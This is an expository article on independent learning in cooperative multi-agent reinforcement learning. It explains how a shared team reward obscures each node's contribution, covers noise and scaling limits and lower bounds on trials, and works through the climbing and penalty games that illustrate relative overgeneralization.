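# Independent learning under a shared penalty in cooperative multi-agent control

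## The control problem: many nodes, one reward

In cooperative multi-agent control, several decision-makers with a shared goal run one system. They may be traffic lights in a city, valves on a machine or programs working on one job. Each decision-maker, called a node or agent, chooses its own action from what it can observe, and the outcome depends on all the nodes' actions together. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, the nodes receive a reward, a number that grades the outcome, and change their behaviour to get more of it. They are not told which actions are right. Often the whole team receives the same reward, so each node has to learn its own part from a grade for the group.

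*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic signals on a three-by-three grid of junctions with the street geometry of central Athens. Each junction is a node. At every step it picks one of eight signal phases (a phase is a set of movements that get green together) using only local information, which consists of 79 numbers about the traffic on its own approaches and the state of its own and its neighbours' signals. The nine choices make up the joint action, which has 8<sup>9</sup> possibilities, about 134 million. Each junction also has its own score, which is higher when traffic on its incoming roads moves fast and queues are short, but Pei and colleagues train every junction on the sum of the nine scores. If one junction locks up, the reward therefore drops for all nine, even if the other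 eight clear their queues.

Giving every node the same reward is a design choice. Su, Sun and Deng (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Multi-Agent Traffic Coordination*, also use one shared reward for every junction, the negative of the average waiting time across the network. The traffic controller in *CoordLight* (2026) computes a separate reward for each junction. *Bypassing the CSI Bottleneck* (2026) splits a radio-reflecting surface among agents and gives each a hybrid reward that includes the average signal strength across all users as one part.

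Local rewards, which depend only on a node or its neighbourhood, give cleaner feedback than a shared reward, but they can set the nodes against each other. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) gives the example of two agents that meet at a narrow bridge. Each earns reward only for its own crossing, so neither gives way, and both stay stuck. Under a shared reward, a node can't gain at the team's expense. Some tasks, such as the air-jet surface described below, also have no local score to use as a reward.

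### The cooperative Markov game

The standard model for all this is the Markov game. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, define it by these ingredients:

- a number $m$ of agents and a set $S$ of states the system can be in;
- for each agent $i$, a set $A_i$ of actions, so that a joint action is a list $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$;
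- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent.

The game is fully cooperative when all the reward functions are the same, $R_1 = \dots = R_m = R$. Most of the difficulty arises because $R$ takes the whole list of actions and returns a single number.

A node's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The goal is to find the policies that maximise the team's expected discounted return, $E\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a Markov game, every agent sees the full state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a more realistic variant, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision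 process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent acts only on its local observations and the team receives one joint reward.

The air-jet surface fits the simpler model well. In *Designing decentralized controllers for distributed-air-jet MEMS-based micromanipulators by reinforcement learning*, Matignon, Laurent and colleagues simulated a small plate with 96 air nozzles that float an object and push it about. Each valve can blow one way, blow the other way, or stay closed. In the smaller of two tasks, ten controllers, each in charge of one column of nozzles, had to hold a cylinder at a target point along a line. The state is the cylinder's current and previous positions. All ten controllers receive 1 when both positions lie within half a millimetre of the target, −1 when the cylinder leaves the working area, and 0 otherwise. The cylinder has only one position, so there are no separate outcomes for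 which to reward each controller. When it slides off the end, even the controllers whose jets were pushing it back receive −1.

### How a single node learns

Q-learning is the simplest method and the one most of the early work uses. For every state $s$ and action $a$ the node stores a value $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the discounted return that follows if it takes $a$ in $s$. After each step, in which it received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

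$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, which is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the node closes. If the task has only one state, the future term disappears and the rule becomes $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$. $Q(a)$ is then a running average of the rewards that followed $a$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting estimate of 0, one reward of −1 brings the estimate to −0.1 and a second brings it to −0.19.

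A node has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently values most, it might never find a better one. Commonly, it acts at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes its highest-valued action. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the node keeps its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof applies to a single learner in an environment whose probabilities do not change.

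Policy-gradient methods choose a node's actions from a policy $\pi_\theta$ rather than from the table. The policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network, and learning shifts them so that actions followed by good outcomes become more probable. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, write the gradient for agent $i$ as $E\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right]$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the average one. In the Athens study, Pei and colleagues use a cruder weight. They multiply the log-probability of each junction's phase by the shared reward itself, so the same total raises or lowers the probabilities of all nine choices together, regardless of which ones helped.

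### Learning alone and learning joint actions

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) names two ways to apply Q-learning with several nodes. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other nodes as part of its environment. A joint-action learner observes the other nodes' actions and keeps a value for every joint action.

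In their two-node game, with numbers in place of symbols, both nodes receive 10 if both pick their first action, 5 if both pick their second, and 0 if they mismatch. An independent learner stores two values, one for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner stores four, one for each pair of actions, and also counts how often its partner has played each action, because it needs those frequencies to choose its own action from the values of the pairs.

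A joint action is an equilibrium if no single node can gain by changing only its own action. This game has two equilibria, the pair of actions that yields 10 and the pair that yields 5. The second is an equilibrium because the reward drops to 0 if only one node changes its action. As Matignon and colleagues point out in their survey, the best joint action in a fully cooperative game is always an equilibrium, but many equilibria are not the best joint action. A team can therefore get stuck at 5 even when each node is choosing its best action given what the other does.

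The main reason to learn per node instead of using a joint-action learner is the number of values that must be stored. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store 42 values per state between them, while a joint-action learner stores 6<sup>7</sup>, or 279,936. The ten air-jet controllers each kept a table of 41 × 41 × 3 entries, about 5,000, where one central table would have needed 41 × 41 × 3<sup>10</sup>, about 99 million. Independent learners' total storage grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while the number of joint actions multiplies with every node added. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of ten actions per agent, where $N$ agents have 10<sup>N</sup> joint actions.

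The other reason is that nodes often can't see each other's actions. It is hard for a robot to infer from sensor readings what another robot has just decided to do. Links between the nodes would help, but the wiring and processing are also difficult on a surface with 96 jets.

The extra information also has limited benefit. Claus and Boutilier compared the two kinds of learner on a game in which either matching pair of actions earns a reward of 10, and the joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster. A joint-action learner may have learned the exact value of each pair of actions, but it controls only its own action. It still has to average those values over how often its partner chooses each action, and the result is roughly the value an independent learner already has in its table.

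Independent learning gives up the convergence guarantee. Because the other nodes are learning too, each node's environment keeps changing, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem no longer applies. The method can still work. The ten air-jet controllers were plain independent Q-learners, and after 300 practice trials in simulation they could bring the cylinder to its target in about 0.2 seconds and hold it there against small shoves.

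### Ten nodes with two settings each

A toy problem isolates the difficulty. Each of ten nodes chooses between two settings, one right and one wrong. All ten receive a reward of 0 if every node chooses correctly, and −1 otherwise. There is only one state, and no node observes another's setting. Of the 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 joint actions, only one yields a reward of 0.

In one round, nodes 1 to 9 choose the right setting, node 10 chooses the wrong one, and all ten receive −1. Suppose they are independent Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 and every estimate starts at 0. Node 10 correctly lowers its estimate of the wrong setting to −0.1, but the same rule makes the other nine lower their estimates of the right setting to −0.1. Each of those nine now rates the wrong setting, untried and still at 0, above the right one. If every node takes its higher-rated setting next time, nine nodes switch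 to the wrong setting and node 10 switches to the right one. The team has gone from one error to nine, but the reward is still −1, so it doesn't reflect the increase in errors.

Claus and Boutilier proved that, under certain conditions on exploration, both kinds of learner end up at an equilibrium. That guarantee is very weak in this game because most of the equilibria include wrong nodes. If only one node is wrong, the joint action is not an equilibrium, because that node could raise the reward by switching. But if two or more nodes are wrong, no single switch changes the reward, so all 1,013 such joint actions are equilibria.

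A shared reward can also reinforce an agent's bad action when a teammate does well. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather resources on a grid, where the team receives +1 whenever either agent collects one. If agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects one elsewhere, A receives +1 and becomes more likely to walk away next time.

This difficulty is called structural credit assignment, the problem of working out which node was responsible for a reward. Temporal credit assignment is the separate problem of working out which moment was responsible, as when a chess player loses because of a move near the start of the game. The ten-node example has no temporal problem because each round ends immediately, but most real tasks have both problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that designers of teams of language-model agents also have to divide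 credit across both agents and time.

Structural credit raises two separate questions, whether a node can detect its own effect and whether its average reward favors the right action. In the ten-node example, a node can hardly ever detect its effect, because its setting changes the reward only when the other nine are all right. Its average reward does favor the right setting. The wrong setting always gives a reward of −1, so the right one can never average worse, and a node that tried both for long enough would learn which is right if the other nine were sometimes all right. Other tasks penalize a near miss so heavily that the right action averages worse than a cautious one while teammates are still making mistakes. More training with such teammates then reinforces the wrong action.

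## How a shared penalty hides what each node did

In the ten-node example, the right setting earns more on average than the wrong one, but the margin depends on the other nine nodes. Suppose each of them is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest. With $n$ nodes in all, a node that chooses the right setting receives 0 only if its $n-1$ teammates are all right too, which has probability $p^{n-1}$. Otherwise it receives −1 despite its correct choice. The wrong setting always yields −1, so the average rewards are

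$$\text{right: } -(1-p^{n-1}), \qquad \text{wrong: } -1,$$

so the gain from being right is $p^{n-1}$.

| Chance that each teammate is right | How often a correct node gets −1 (10 nodes) | Gain from being right (10 nodes) | Gain from being right (100 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.6% | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 61% | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 1/512 | about 10<sup>−30</sup> |

The gain is a probability, so it can't be negative. In this game the shared penalty slows learning but doesn't point the nodes in the wrong direction.

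The slowdown can be enormous. Ten nodes choosing at random all choose correctly once in 1,024 rounds on average, and twenty nodes do so about once in a million. The first reward of 0 identifies the correct joint action, because it occurs only when every node chooses correctly. Until then, each −1 rules out only one joint action. Even a central controller that tried the 1,024 joint actions without repeating any would need about 512 tries on average, and no search method can do better.

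The difficulty comes from making each node's reward depend on all the other nodes, not from the penalty itself. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the team receives 1 when all ten nodes are right and 0 otherwise. No reward is negative, but a node's gain from being right is still $p^{n-1}$.

### A reward that counts the errors

A more informative shared reward is the negative of the fraction of nodes in error. If three of the ten nodes are wrong, all ten receive −0.3. With $n$ nodes, a node that switches from wrong to right raises the reward by exactly $1/n$, whatever its teammates do. That is 0.1 for ten nodes and 0.001 for a thousand.

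The node has to detect this change against the variation that its teammates cause. If each teammate is right with probability $p$, their errors make the reward vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n-1)p(1-p)}/n$. As the team grows, this variation shrinks more slowly than the change the node has to detect. At $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.15 for ten nodes, which is 1.5 times the change, and 0.016 for a thousand nodes, which is 16 times the change.

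Suppose a node tries each of its settings $k$ times and compares the two averages. For the true gap to be twice the standard deviation of the measured gap, it needs

$$k = 8(n-1)\,p(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$, that is 18 trials of each setting for ten nodes, 198 for a hundred and 1,998 for a thousand. All the nodes can learn from the same rounds if they choose their settings independently. The number of rounds therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes instead of doubling with each added node, though a city's traffic lights would still need many rounds.

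### A lower limit on the number of trials

Most of this growth remains even with a cleverer method than comparing averages. In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng prove a limit for any method that learns only from the shared reward. In their model, each agent has a state that changes according to its own action and the states of its neighbours. Each agent also has a local reward between 0 and 1, and the shared reward is the average of the local ones. A trial is a run of $T$ steps.

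The proof needs only a very simple case, with one step, one state and two actions per agent. One of the two actions earns a local reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The shared reward is then the share of agents that chose correctly, so this is the error-counting game with 1 added to the reward. Bagnell and Ng count how many different answers a method could possibly give:

1. The average of $n$ zeros and ones can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of rewards.
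2. A method that makes no random choices bases its final joint action on that sequence alone. It therefore has at most $(n+1)^m$ possible answers.
3. Suppose a coin toss decides which action is right for each agent. Any one answer then matches about half of the agents. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its mean, the chance that it matches at least 90% of them is at most $e^{-0.32n}$.
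4. The chance that any of the possible answers does this well is at most $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$. If $m$ is too small, this is below one quarter, so at least one assignment of right actions defeats the method.

To guarantee a result within 0.05 of the best possible average, a method therefore needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials in the worst case. The limit also covers methods that make random choices, if their expected performance is the measure. Put in terms of information, the right actions of a thousand agents amount to a thousand yes-or-no facts, and one shared reward with 1,001 possible values can supply at most about ten of them.

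Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, where they say learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. Their formula gives a smaller minimum, about 2,800 days, because of its constant and logarithm. For ten nodes, the minimum is less than one trial, so it rules out nothing. The theorem is informative about how the number of trials grows with the number of agents, and the growth rate it gives is nearly exact. In this simple game, a central experimenter could change one agent's action at a time, watch whether the reward rises or falls, and finish in $n+1$ trials for $n$ agents. No method can improve on that by much more than a logarithmic factor.

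Local rewards greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If each agent in the simple game saw its own 0 or 1, two trials would be enough for a team of any size. For the full model, with changing states and neighbours, Bagnell and Ng prove that a number of trials proportional to $\log n$ is enough. Their procedure runs an exploratory policy, estimates every agent's local rewards and transition probabilities, and then computes the best policy for the estimated model offline. Each trial yields data about all the agents. The number of quantities to estimate grows with $n$, but the chance that a given estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the amount of data, so a much larger team needs only a little more data.

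The guarantee holds only if the designer knows which agents influence which and no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. The exploratory policy must also reach every combination of neighbouring states and the agent's own action often enough, which Bagnell and Ng concede is a fairly strong assumption. Random actions are enough if every agent's starting state is random and every state has some minimum probability. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the size of a neighbourhood. Solving the estimated model can take a great deal of computation, but the method saves experience with the real system, which is usually scarcer than computation when the system is a city.

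Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, later found a way to learn policies directly in a very similar model. They prove that other agents' influence on an agent's action values shrinks exponentially with their distance in the network. Each agent can therefore ignore those beyond a chosen distance with little loss of accuracy. The complexity of the algorithm depends on the largest neighbourhood within that distance instead of on the whole network. However, the algorithm is only guaranteed to find a policy near a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and this may not be the best policy.

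The first of Bagnell and Ng's two demonstrations used 400 independent agents with two actions each. The correct action earned a local reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the wrong one with probability 0.2. Choosing correctly therefore raises an agent's own average reward by 0.6 but the shared reward by only 0.0015. If every agent acts at random, the shared reward has a standard deviation of 0.025. A learner given the local rewards learned faster than one that inferred them from the shared reward by least squares, a standard method of fitting a model to noisy data. A gradient method that used the shared reward without building a model did significantly worse than both.

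The second task, SysAdmin, is a ring of computers that fail at random and are more likely to fail if a neighbour has failed. The agents choose which machines to reboot to keep as many running as possible. With 10 and 20 agents, a policy-gradient method learned much faster from neighbourhood rewards than from the shared one. The number of examples it needed with neighbourhood rewards stayed about the same up to more than 100 agents, while the number it needed with the shared reward grew roughly linearly, as predicted. With neighbourhood rewards, however, a gradient method is no longer guaranteed to reach the policy that is best for the team.

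### Why independent updates are still correct on average

In policy-gradient methods, nodes that each learn alone from the shared reward follow exactly the same gradient as a central learner would. This is a good argument against treating misplaced blame as a fault in learning.

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, prove this in a few lines. If the nodes choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the nodes' own probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per node. Node $i$'s parameters $\theta_i$ appear only in its own term, so

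$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \prod_{k} \pi_k(a_k) = \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i).$$

A central learner would multiply the left-hand side by the shared reward to update node $i$. Node $i$ receives the same reward and can compute the right-hand side from its own action and policy, without access to the other nodes' choices. Given the same starting point and data, the two procedures make identical updates at every step.

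Bartlett and Baxter (1999), in *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn*, prove the same equivalence for a gradient method that maximises long-run average reward. They treat each neuron in a simulated network as an agent with two actions, firing or not firing. All the neurons receive the same reward, and each adjusts its own connections without any other message from the rest.

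By this argument, the penalties that correct nodes receive cancel out over many rounds. The ten-node example bears that out, and it also shows how badly a single round can mislead. Let every node, including the one that is learning, be right with probability 0.9, and let the node estimate how the team's reward changes as its own probability of being right increases. Three things can happen in a round:

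- All ten nodes are right (35% of rounds). The reward is 0 and the estimate is 0.
- The node is right but a teammate is wrong (55%). The estimate is $-1/0.9$, or −1.11, which pushes the node away from the right setting.
- The node is wrong (10%). The estimate is $1/0.1$, or +10, which pushes it strongly towards the right setting.

The average is 0.39, the same $p^9$ as before. But more than half of the rounds push the node the wrong way, and the average is positive only because of a few large corrections. The standard deviation is about 3.2, eight times the average.

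Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward can remove some of this noise without changing the average gradient. With a baseline of −1, failure counts as 0 and success as 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.53. But a baseline can't supply missing information. When every node is right only half the time, the standard deviation is still 32 times the average gradient, and a node has to average about a thousand rounds to bring the noise down to the size of that gradient.

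Peshkin and colleagues trained a team of two players on a six-by-five soccer grid, where each player saw only the neighbouring cells and who had the ball. The independent gradient learners did considerably better than a central Q-learner with the same restricted view. Against a defender and more than two players that chased the ball, the learners mostly rushed to their own goal and stayed there. Peshkin and colleagues left open whether, in more complex problems, "the gradient remains strong enough to drive the search effectively".

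The equivalence also requires all the nodes to learn at the same time, and it leads only to a local optimum, a point where no small change improves the team's result. Some local optima are not equilibria, because one node could do better by making a large change to its policy. A central learner that updates independent policies cannot coordinate the nodes' random choices. Peshkin and colleagues give the example of a diet that should be vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If separate nodes choose the drink and the food at random, they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

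### How the noise grows with the team

A gradient that is correct on average is useful only if the nodes can afford enough rounds to estimate it. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, work out how much noise the teammates add. They compare two ways for a node to weight its update. One uses the value of the joint action that the team actually took. The other uses the value of the node's own action, averaged over everything its teammates might have done. Both give the same gradient on average, and the difference in their variance is at most

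$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most any one node's choice can move the expected return from that node's average, and $B$ is the largest possible size of $\nabla \log \pi_i$. The factor $n-1$ appears because each teammate's random choices can add variance.

Kuba and colleagues call the quieter version decentralised, but the name can mislead. This version assumes that each node has the exact average value of each of its own actions, which a node learning alone does not have at the start. In a one-step task with a fixed reward for each joint action, the value of the joint action is the reward received, so the noisier version is exactly the independent update in Peshkin and colleagues' theorem.

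The formula gives an upper limit, so the noise can grow linearly but need not. Its effect depends on how large it is relative to the gradient. In the error-counting game, the variance of the reward falls as nodes join, but the square of the signal falls faster, so the ratio of variance to squared signal rises in proportion to the number of nodes. With the all-or-nothing penalty, the reward always lies between −1 and 0, which caps its variance, and the problem is that the gradient shrinks towards zero.

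Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, directly measured how the variance of gradient estimates grows with the number of agents. In their one-step congestion game, each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources with different capacities, and the agents share a cost that rises steeply when a resource is overloaded. They could compute the exact gradient in this simple game, so they measured how far the sampled estimates scatter around it. The variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, which is slightly more than linear.

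They saw a similar decline in a simulated cloud-computing task, where each agent assigns incoming jobs to servers and scores closer to zero are better. They compared independent learners with agents that also had guidance from a model of efficient server loads. The model gives each agent a signal showing whether its own action moves the loads towards or away from the efficient level. In the congestion game, the variance of that signal levelled off at about 2. With two agents, the methods performed about equally. With five, the independent learners reached −23.0 and the guided ones −11.0. With ten, the scores were −28.7 and −9.7, even though the independent learners trained two and a half times as long. The guided agents had knowledge that the others lacked, so noise can't account for the whole gap. But the gap widens as agents are added, as expected from the variance results.

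When each node interacts with only some of the others, it can reduce the noise in its estimate by leaving out irrelevant teammates. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a building with several temperature zones, where heat passes through shared walls. From a map of which agents affect which, they work out the set of agents that each node's local value depends on, and prove that a gradient estimate restricted to these sets has lower total variance than one that uses every agent. In the ten-node example, each node's set is the whole team, so no teammates can be left out.

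### Noise from exploration

Teammates would cause trouble even if they had already learned their parts, because they continue to explore. If each of $n$ nodes explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one explores in a given round is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Matignon and colleagues use the term "global exploration rate" for the probability that at least one node explores in a given round. For ten nodes that each explore a tenth of the time, it is 65%. If exploring means trying the other setting, a team that has learned all ten right settings would still receive −1 in about two rounds out of three.

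A node's reward doesn't show whether a teammate explored, changed its policy permanently, or acted as usual while the environment produced a bad result at random. These causes call for different responses. If a node adapts to a teammate's brief exploration as though it were a permanent policy change, the node may abandon a correct action, and that change disturbs the other nodes. Matignon and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle.

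Lowering each node's exploration rate reduces the disturbance but makes some mistakes much harder to correct. To keep the global rate at 10%, each of the ten nodes could explore only about 1% of the time. Suppose the team is stuck at an equilibrium where two nodes are wrong. It finds the answer only if both switch in the same round while the other eight stay put. This happens about once in 230 rounds if each node explores 10% of the time, but only about once in 11,000 if each explores 1% of the time.

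### Teammates that keep learning

Exploration is harder to average out because the teammates' underlying behaviour changes as they learn. In the ten-node example, the right setting yields an average reward of −0.998 when each teammate is right half the time, and −0.61 when each is right nine times out of ten. A node that keeps a running average therefore mixes rewards from its teammates' earlier behaviour with rewards from their current behaviour. This is the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity, in which the value of the same action in the same state changes over time.

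A shared reward can undo learning that had already succeeded. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, placed ten Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid world. An agent earned 20 for passing through one particular cell and 10 for another, and lost 1 for bumping into a wall. The agents didn't get in each other's way, but each received the sum of all ten rewards. About half of them found the best policy fairly early. When the others found it too and began to collect more reward, the early learners' performance dropped sharply. Their own task had not changed, but the reward they received after each move now included a larger and less familiar amount from the other agents.

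A constant contribution from teammates would have done no harm, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which action looks best. Chang and colleagues therefore had each agent model the shared reward as its own reward for the current state plus a term that drifts over time. Each agent estimated both parts with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and learned only from the estimate of its own reward. Seven of the ten agents then settled on the best policy and three on a slightly worse one, which Chang and colleagues attributed mostly to the exploration rate.

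Policy-gradient learners can handle teammates that change at the same time if they use only fresh rounds and take small steps, because the simultaneous changes then form the team's joint step along its gradient. But to average out the noise, every node has to hold its policy still for many rounds between steps, and the number of rounds grows with the team. The Kalman filter avoids that wait but relies on the reward being at least roughly a sum of separate contributions. Under the all-or-nothing penalty, a node changes the reward by either the whole difference between 0 and −1 or nothing, depending on its teammates, so there is no fixed personal share for the filter to recover.

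## When the right action scores worse than a safe one

Suppose each of the ten nodes also has a third setting, called safe. If any node picks safe, all ten receive −0.5. Otherwise, as before, all receive 0 if every node is right and −1 if any node is wrong. The best joint action is still for all ten to be right, but a node that learns from its average reward may now settle on safe.

Let each teammate be right with probability $p$ and wrong otherwise, and suppose for the moment that the teammates never play safe. The node's average rewards are

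$$\text{right: } -(1-p^{9}), \qquad \text{safe: } -0.5.$$

In a team of 10, the right action scores better than the safe one only if $p^{9} > 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that each teammate picks the right action. Each teammate must therefore already be right more than 92.6% of the time. In a team of 50, the condition is $p^{49} > 0.5$, which raises the threshold to 98.6%.

Teammates that sometimes play safe don't change this threshold. When any teammate plays safe, the reward is −0.5 whatever the node chooses, so only the other rounds affect the comparison, and $p$ becomes the chance that a teammate is right when it isn't playing safe. If all ten nodes start by choosing among the three settings at random, $p$ is 0.5. The right setting then averages −0.513 and the safe one −0.5. The safe setting's advantage is small because at least one of the nine teammates plays safe in 97% of rounds.

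Exploration can also undo a solution the team has already found. Suppose every node prefers the right setting but, with probability $\varepsilon$, picks one of the three settings at random. When $\varepsilon$ is above a certain threshold, the teammates' random choices make the safe setting score better than the right one again.

| Nodes | How often each teammate must be right | Exploration rate above which safe scores better |
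|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.1% | 41% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 21% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 2.1% |

More data does not help when the safe setting is available and teammates are below the threshold. In the two-setting version, averaging over enough rounds would show that right is better. Here, more rounds only strengthen the evidence for playing safe, because playing safe does raise the team's average reward while the teammates are this unreliable. A central learner that adjusted ten separate policies would also move towards safe, since the exact gradient leads there and, as Peshkin and colleagues showed, independent gradient learners follow the same gradient as a central one.

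Once two or more nodes choose the safe action, no single node can change the reward by switching. All ten choosing it is therefore an equilibrium, with a reward of −0.5, and a team can stay there indefinitely.

The same effect appears even in a simulation that computes action values exactly instead of estimating them from trials, so there is no sampling noise. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents move a point around a grid, each controlling one coordinate. The best place to stay is (2,2), but if either agent slips to 1 or 3 while the other stays at 2, both receive −10. The point (4,4) gives a lower reward but is less sensitive to slips. Agents that maximised their average reward tended to settle at (4,4).

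### The climbing game

Two agents with three actions each are enough to produce the problem. Claus and Boutilier introduced the standard example, the climbing game, in which both agents receive the number in the cell where their choices meet:

| Row agent's action | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **11** | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | **7** | 6 |
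| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The two equilibria are in bold. If both agents play a, they get a reward of 11, the highest possible, and if both play b, they get 7. Both playing c is not an equilibrium, because the row agent could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

At the start of training, each agent faces a partner that picks its actions more or less at random. Against a partner that plays each action a third of the time, the row agent's averages are

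$$Q(a) = \frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33, \quad Q(b) = \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67, \quad Q(c) = \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67.$$

For the row agent, the best action has the lowest average. The table is not symmetric, so the column agent's averages differ (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67), but c has by far the highest average for that agent too.

When Claus and Boutilier ran the game for 2,500 rounds with exploration that gradually died away, the learners took this path:

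1. Both agents settle on c and receive 5.
2. The row agent tries b now and then. Against a partner that plays c, b pays 6, so the row agent switches to b.
3. The column agent now faces a partner that plays b, against which c pays 6 and b pays 7. It switches to b as well.
4. Both agents now receive 7, and neither can improve on it alone. Trying a costs them −30.

The reward rises from 5 to 6 to 7 but never reaches 11, because both agents would have to switch to a at about the same time and keep playing it. If an agent has learned that a is worth −30 against a partner that plays b, then with a learning rate of 0.1 it would need 23 rounds in which both agents happen to try a, without trying a alone in between, before its estimate for a passed 7. Against a partner that plays only a or b, an agent would prefer a to b only if the partner played a at least 47% of the time.

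Claus and Boutilier's proof that learners end up at an equilibrium assumes that exploration dies away, which makes these joint attempts increasingly rare. They also note that, in practice, each move along the path takes longer than the last, because it needs exploration to reveal the better reply, and both exploration and the learning rate are falling.

### The penalty game

In their other example, the penalty game, the designer can adjust how much a mismatch costs. The number $k$ is zero or negative:

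| Row agent's action | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **10** | 0 | $k$ |
| b | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| c | $k$ | 0 | **10** |

The two best joint actions are both agents playing a and both playing c. Action b is the safe choice because it pays 2 if both agents pick it and never pays less than 0. Against a random partner, a and c each average $(10+k)/3$ and b averages 2/3, so b looks best if $k$ is below −8. The margin is small at $k=-10$, where b averages 0.67 and a and c average 0, but at $k=-100$ a and c average −30.

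Claus and Boutilier found that the larger the penalty, the less likely the agents were to reach one of the action pairs worth 10. Their plotted results come from joint-action learners, but they report the same general pattern for independent learners.

### Relative overgeneralization and its relatives

Researchers use several overlapping names for these failures. The most specific is relative overgeneralization, which Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define for a game with a best equilibrium $M$ and a worse equilibrium $N$. It occurs when agents prefer $N$ because each agent's part in $N$ does better than its part in $M$ when paired with arbitrary actions by the partner. If $i_M$ and $i_N$ are one agent's actions in the two equilibria and $j$ runs over the partner's actions, the condition is

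$$\sum_j R(i_M, j) < \sum_j R(i_N, j),$$

and the corresponding inequality must hold for the partner. The sums give every partner action equal weight. For a partner with known habits, each term would be multiplied by the probability of that action.

Wei and Luke illustrate the definition with a game that has no negative rewards at all:

| Row agent's action | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
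|---|---|---|---|
| a | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | **7** |

Against a random partner, action a averages 3.33, b averages 3.67 and c averages 4.33. Agents that choose actions by their averages tend to end up with 7 instead of 10. A large penalty makes the problem worse, but the problem also arises without one when the best action scores well with only one partner action and a mediocre action scores well with several.

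The term comes from Wiegand's work on cooperative coevolution, in which separate populations of candidate solutions evolve and are scored as teams. Wei and Luke cite Wiegand's finding that agents can be drawn into the worse equilibrium even when much of their behaviour is random. The inequality explains this finding, because a partner that explores more behaves more like the uniformly random partner against which the worse action scores better.

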